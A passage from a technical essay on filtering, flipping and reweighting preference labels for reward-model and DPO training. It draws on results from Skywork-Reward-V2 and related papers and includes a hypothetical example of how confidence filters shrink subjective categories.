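$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap is 0.14 if training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses this gap to judge how difficult a pair is. It says that earlier filters for preference data had not produced robust enough gains. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) warns in its subtitle of "the hidden risks of difficult examples". But a pair can be difficult because its label is wrong, the answers are equally good, or the model hasn't yet learned the skill. In the last case, the pair may be worth keeping.

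### Dropping labels that a stronger model rejects

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the largest of these filters, which kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. People or language models had checked a small portion of the pairs directly. For the rest, a label could pass if it matched a reward model trained only on human-verified labels and also matched either language model judges or the project's best reward model at that point.

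On an earlier pool of 16 million pairs, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was 72.2 without filtering and 79.0 with it. A version that used a reward model and language model judges but no human guidance reached only 74.2, so most of the gain depended on human work. Policies trained against the final 8-billion-parameter reward model also did better on four chat benchmarks than policies trained against Skywork's older models. One built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9, compared with 34.4 when trained against the best older reward model. The older models had different training data, so the filter may explain only part of the difference.

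The researchers then put the rejected pairs back with their labels flipped, which raised the score on the earlier pool from 79.0 to 83.0. For the final model, the same step raised the mathematics score on RewardBench 2 from 77.6 to 83.1, a larger gain than in any other domain. Dropping the rejected pairs had thrown away useful information about mathematics, a subject with clear answers.

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, concludes the opposite, that removing suspect pairs works better than flipping them. The accuracy of the filter could explain the difference. People agreed with 92% of a sample of Skywork's flips, but with only 60% when two older reward models did the filtering. If the number of labels needed grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, each flipped label is worth about 0.71 of a clean one at 92% accuracy, but only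 0.04 at 60%.

Repeated labels from a stronger model can also make it look more certain than it is. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to relabel each pair in Anthropic's data four times, kept pairs on which at least three labels agreed, and dropped 2–2 splits as vague. But if GPT-4 chose between the two responses at random for some pairs, only 37.5% of those pairs would split 2–2, and the other 62.5% would be kept with labels that look reliable.

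They also used the cleaned test sets to compare four reward models and trained a policy against each with PPO. On harmlessness, the policies ranked in the same order as the reward models. On helpfulness, the policy trained against a reward model with 71.4% accuracy scored slightly higher than the one trained against a model with 79.5%.

### Uneven losses between categories

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in most task categories of public DPO datasets, a reward model rejects a noticeable share of the labels. The researchers see this as support for filtering. A high rejection rate in one category could mean that either its labels or the reward model is bad.

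Skywork's checks help separate the two. Language model judges without human guidance matched human-verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, so using them as a filter would have discarded 25% and 37% of the verified labels. With human guidance and similar examples, they would have discarded 7% and 16%. Human annotators without language model tools matched 81% and 76%, a gap of only five points. Both versions of the filter would therefore remove more subjective labels, relative to objective ones, than human disagreement alone would suggest.

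A hypothetical example shows the effect of a more extreme difference. A developer has 10,000 mathematics pairs and 10,000 creative-writing pairs, and drops every pair in which the reward model gives the higher-scoring answer less than a 60% chance of winning. The reward model's score differences are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 3.2 in mathematics and 0.48 in creative writing. The filter therefore removes 10% of the mathematics pairs and 60% of the creative-writing pairs. The accuracies below assume that the reward model's probabilities are correct.

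| | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept by the single threshold | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 84.6% | 59.3% |
| Accuracy on the pairs kept | 87.8% | 66.1% |
| Pairs kept by an equal quota | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Lowest confidence kept by the quota | 81% | 55% |

Creative writing falls from half of the data to 31%, even though the reward model was already much weaker there. With 4,000 labels instead of 10,000, random errors would be about 1.6 times as large if all labels were equally informative. The loss could be worse because, under Bradley-Terry, the information a label gives about the size of a margin is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and 0.05 for a 95–5 pair. When labels on close pairs reflect annotators' actual preferences, they are the best evidence that the two scores should be close.

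Random label errors also shrink score differences, so a small difference doesn't always mean that the two answers are equally good. A confidence filter would therefore remove more pairs from a category with noisy labels, including some in which one answer is plainly better.

If the developer filters the test set the same way, the reward model's overall accuracy rises from 71.9% to 81.1% without any change to the model. About five points of the increase come from removing close pairs, and the rest from giving creative writing less weight. A developer who reports accuracy on filtered pairs should also report accuracy on all pairs, by category, along with the share of pairs removed.

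### Quotas and extra labels

Removing the least confident 35% of each category also leaves 13,000 pairs, but keeps the categories equal in size. However, it discards mathematics pairs on which the model is as much as 81% confident, while keeping creative writing pairs at 55%. This is a poor choice if the uncertain creative labels are mostly mistakes. It makes more sense if they record real differences in taste, or if the reward model hasn't learned much about creative writing yet.

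The developer could instead keep the single threshold and give each surviving creative pair 2.5 times its normal weight and each mathematics pair 1.1 times. This restores the balance between categories but doesn't recover the close pairs that the threshold removed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests a softer rule that gives less weight to labels from inconsistent annotators, or to labels on questions where small changes of wording alter the answer. When consistent annotators disagree with each other, the rule would treat their disagreement as genuine uncertainty rather than bad data. Setting these weights requires asking annotators repeated questions, and a reward model's confidence can't substitute for their answers.

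Collecting more labels can also show why a pair was uncertain. Adding two labels to each of the 6,000 missing creative pairs would take 12,000 labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that its own annotation cost 10 to 70 cents per pair, and at that rate the labels would cost between $1,200 and $8,400. The developer should keep all three labels for each pair, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement again. For training alone, single labels on 12,000 new creative pairs might be more useful.

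Skywork's researchers focused much of their own labelling on the kinds of pairs that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. For each human-verified pair that the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for language models to label. If the model was right with 55% confidence, they retrieved four, and at 95% only one. In a test of one round, adding similar human-labelled examples to the language models' instructions raised the average score by 0.9 points over labelling without those examples.

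Human checks raised the starting reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators had no extra information, and to 74.2 when they had guidelines, search engines and language model tools. But the annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Creative writing also made up only 4.1% of the pool, so these gains are weak evidence of how much extra labels would help where people disagree most.
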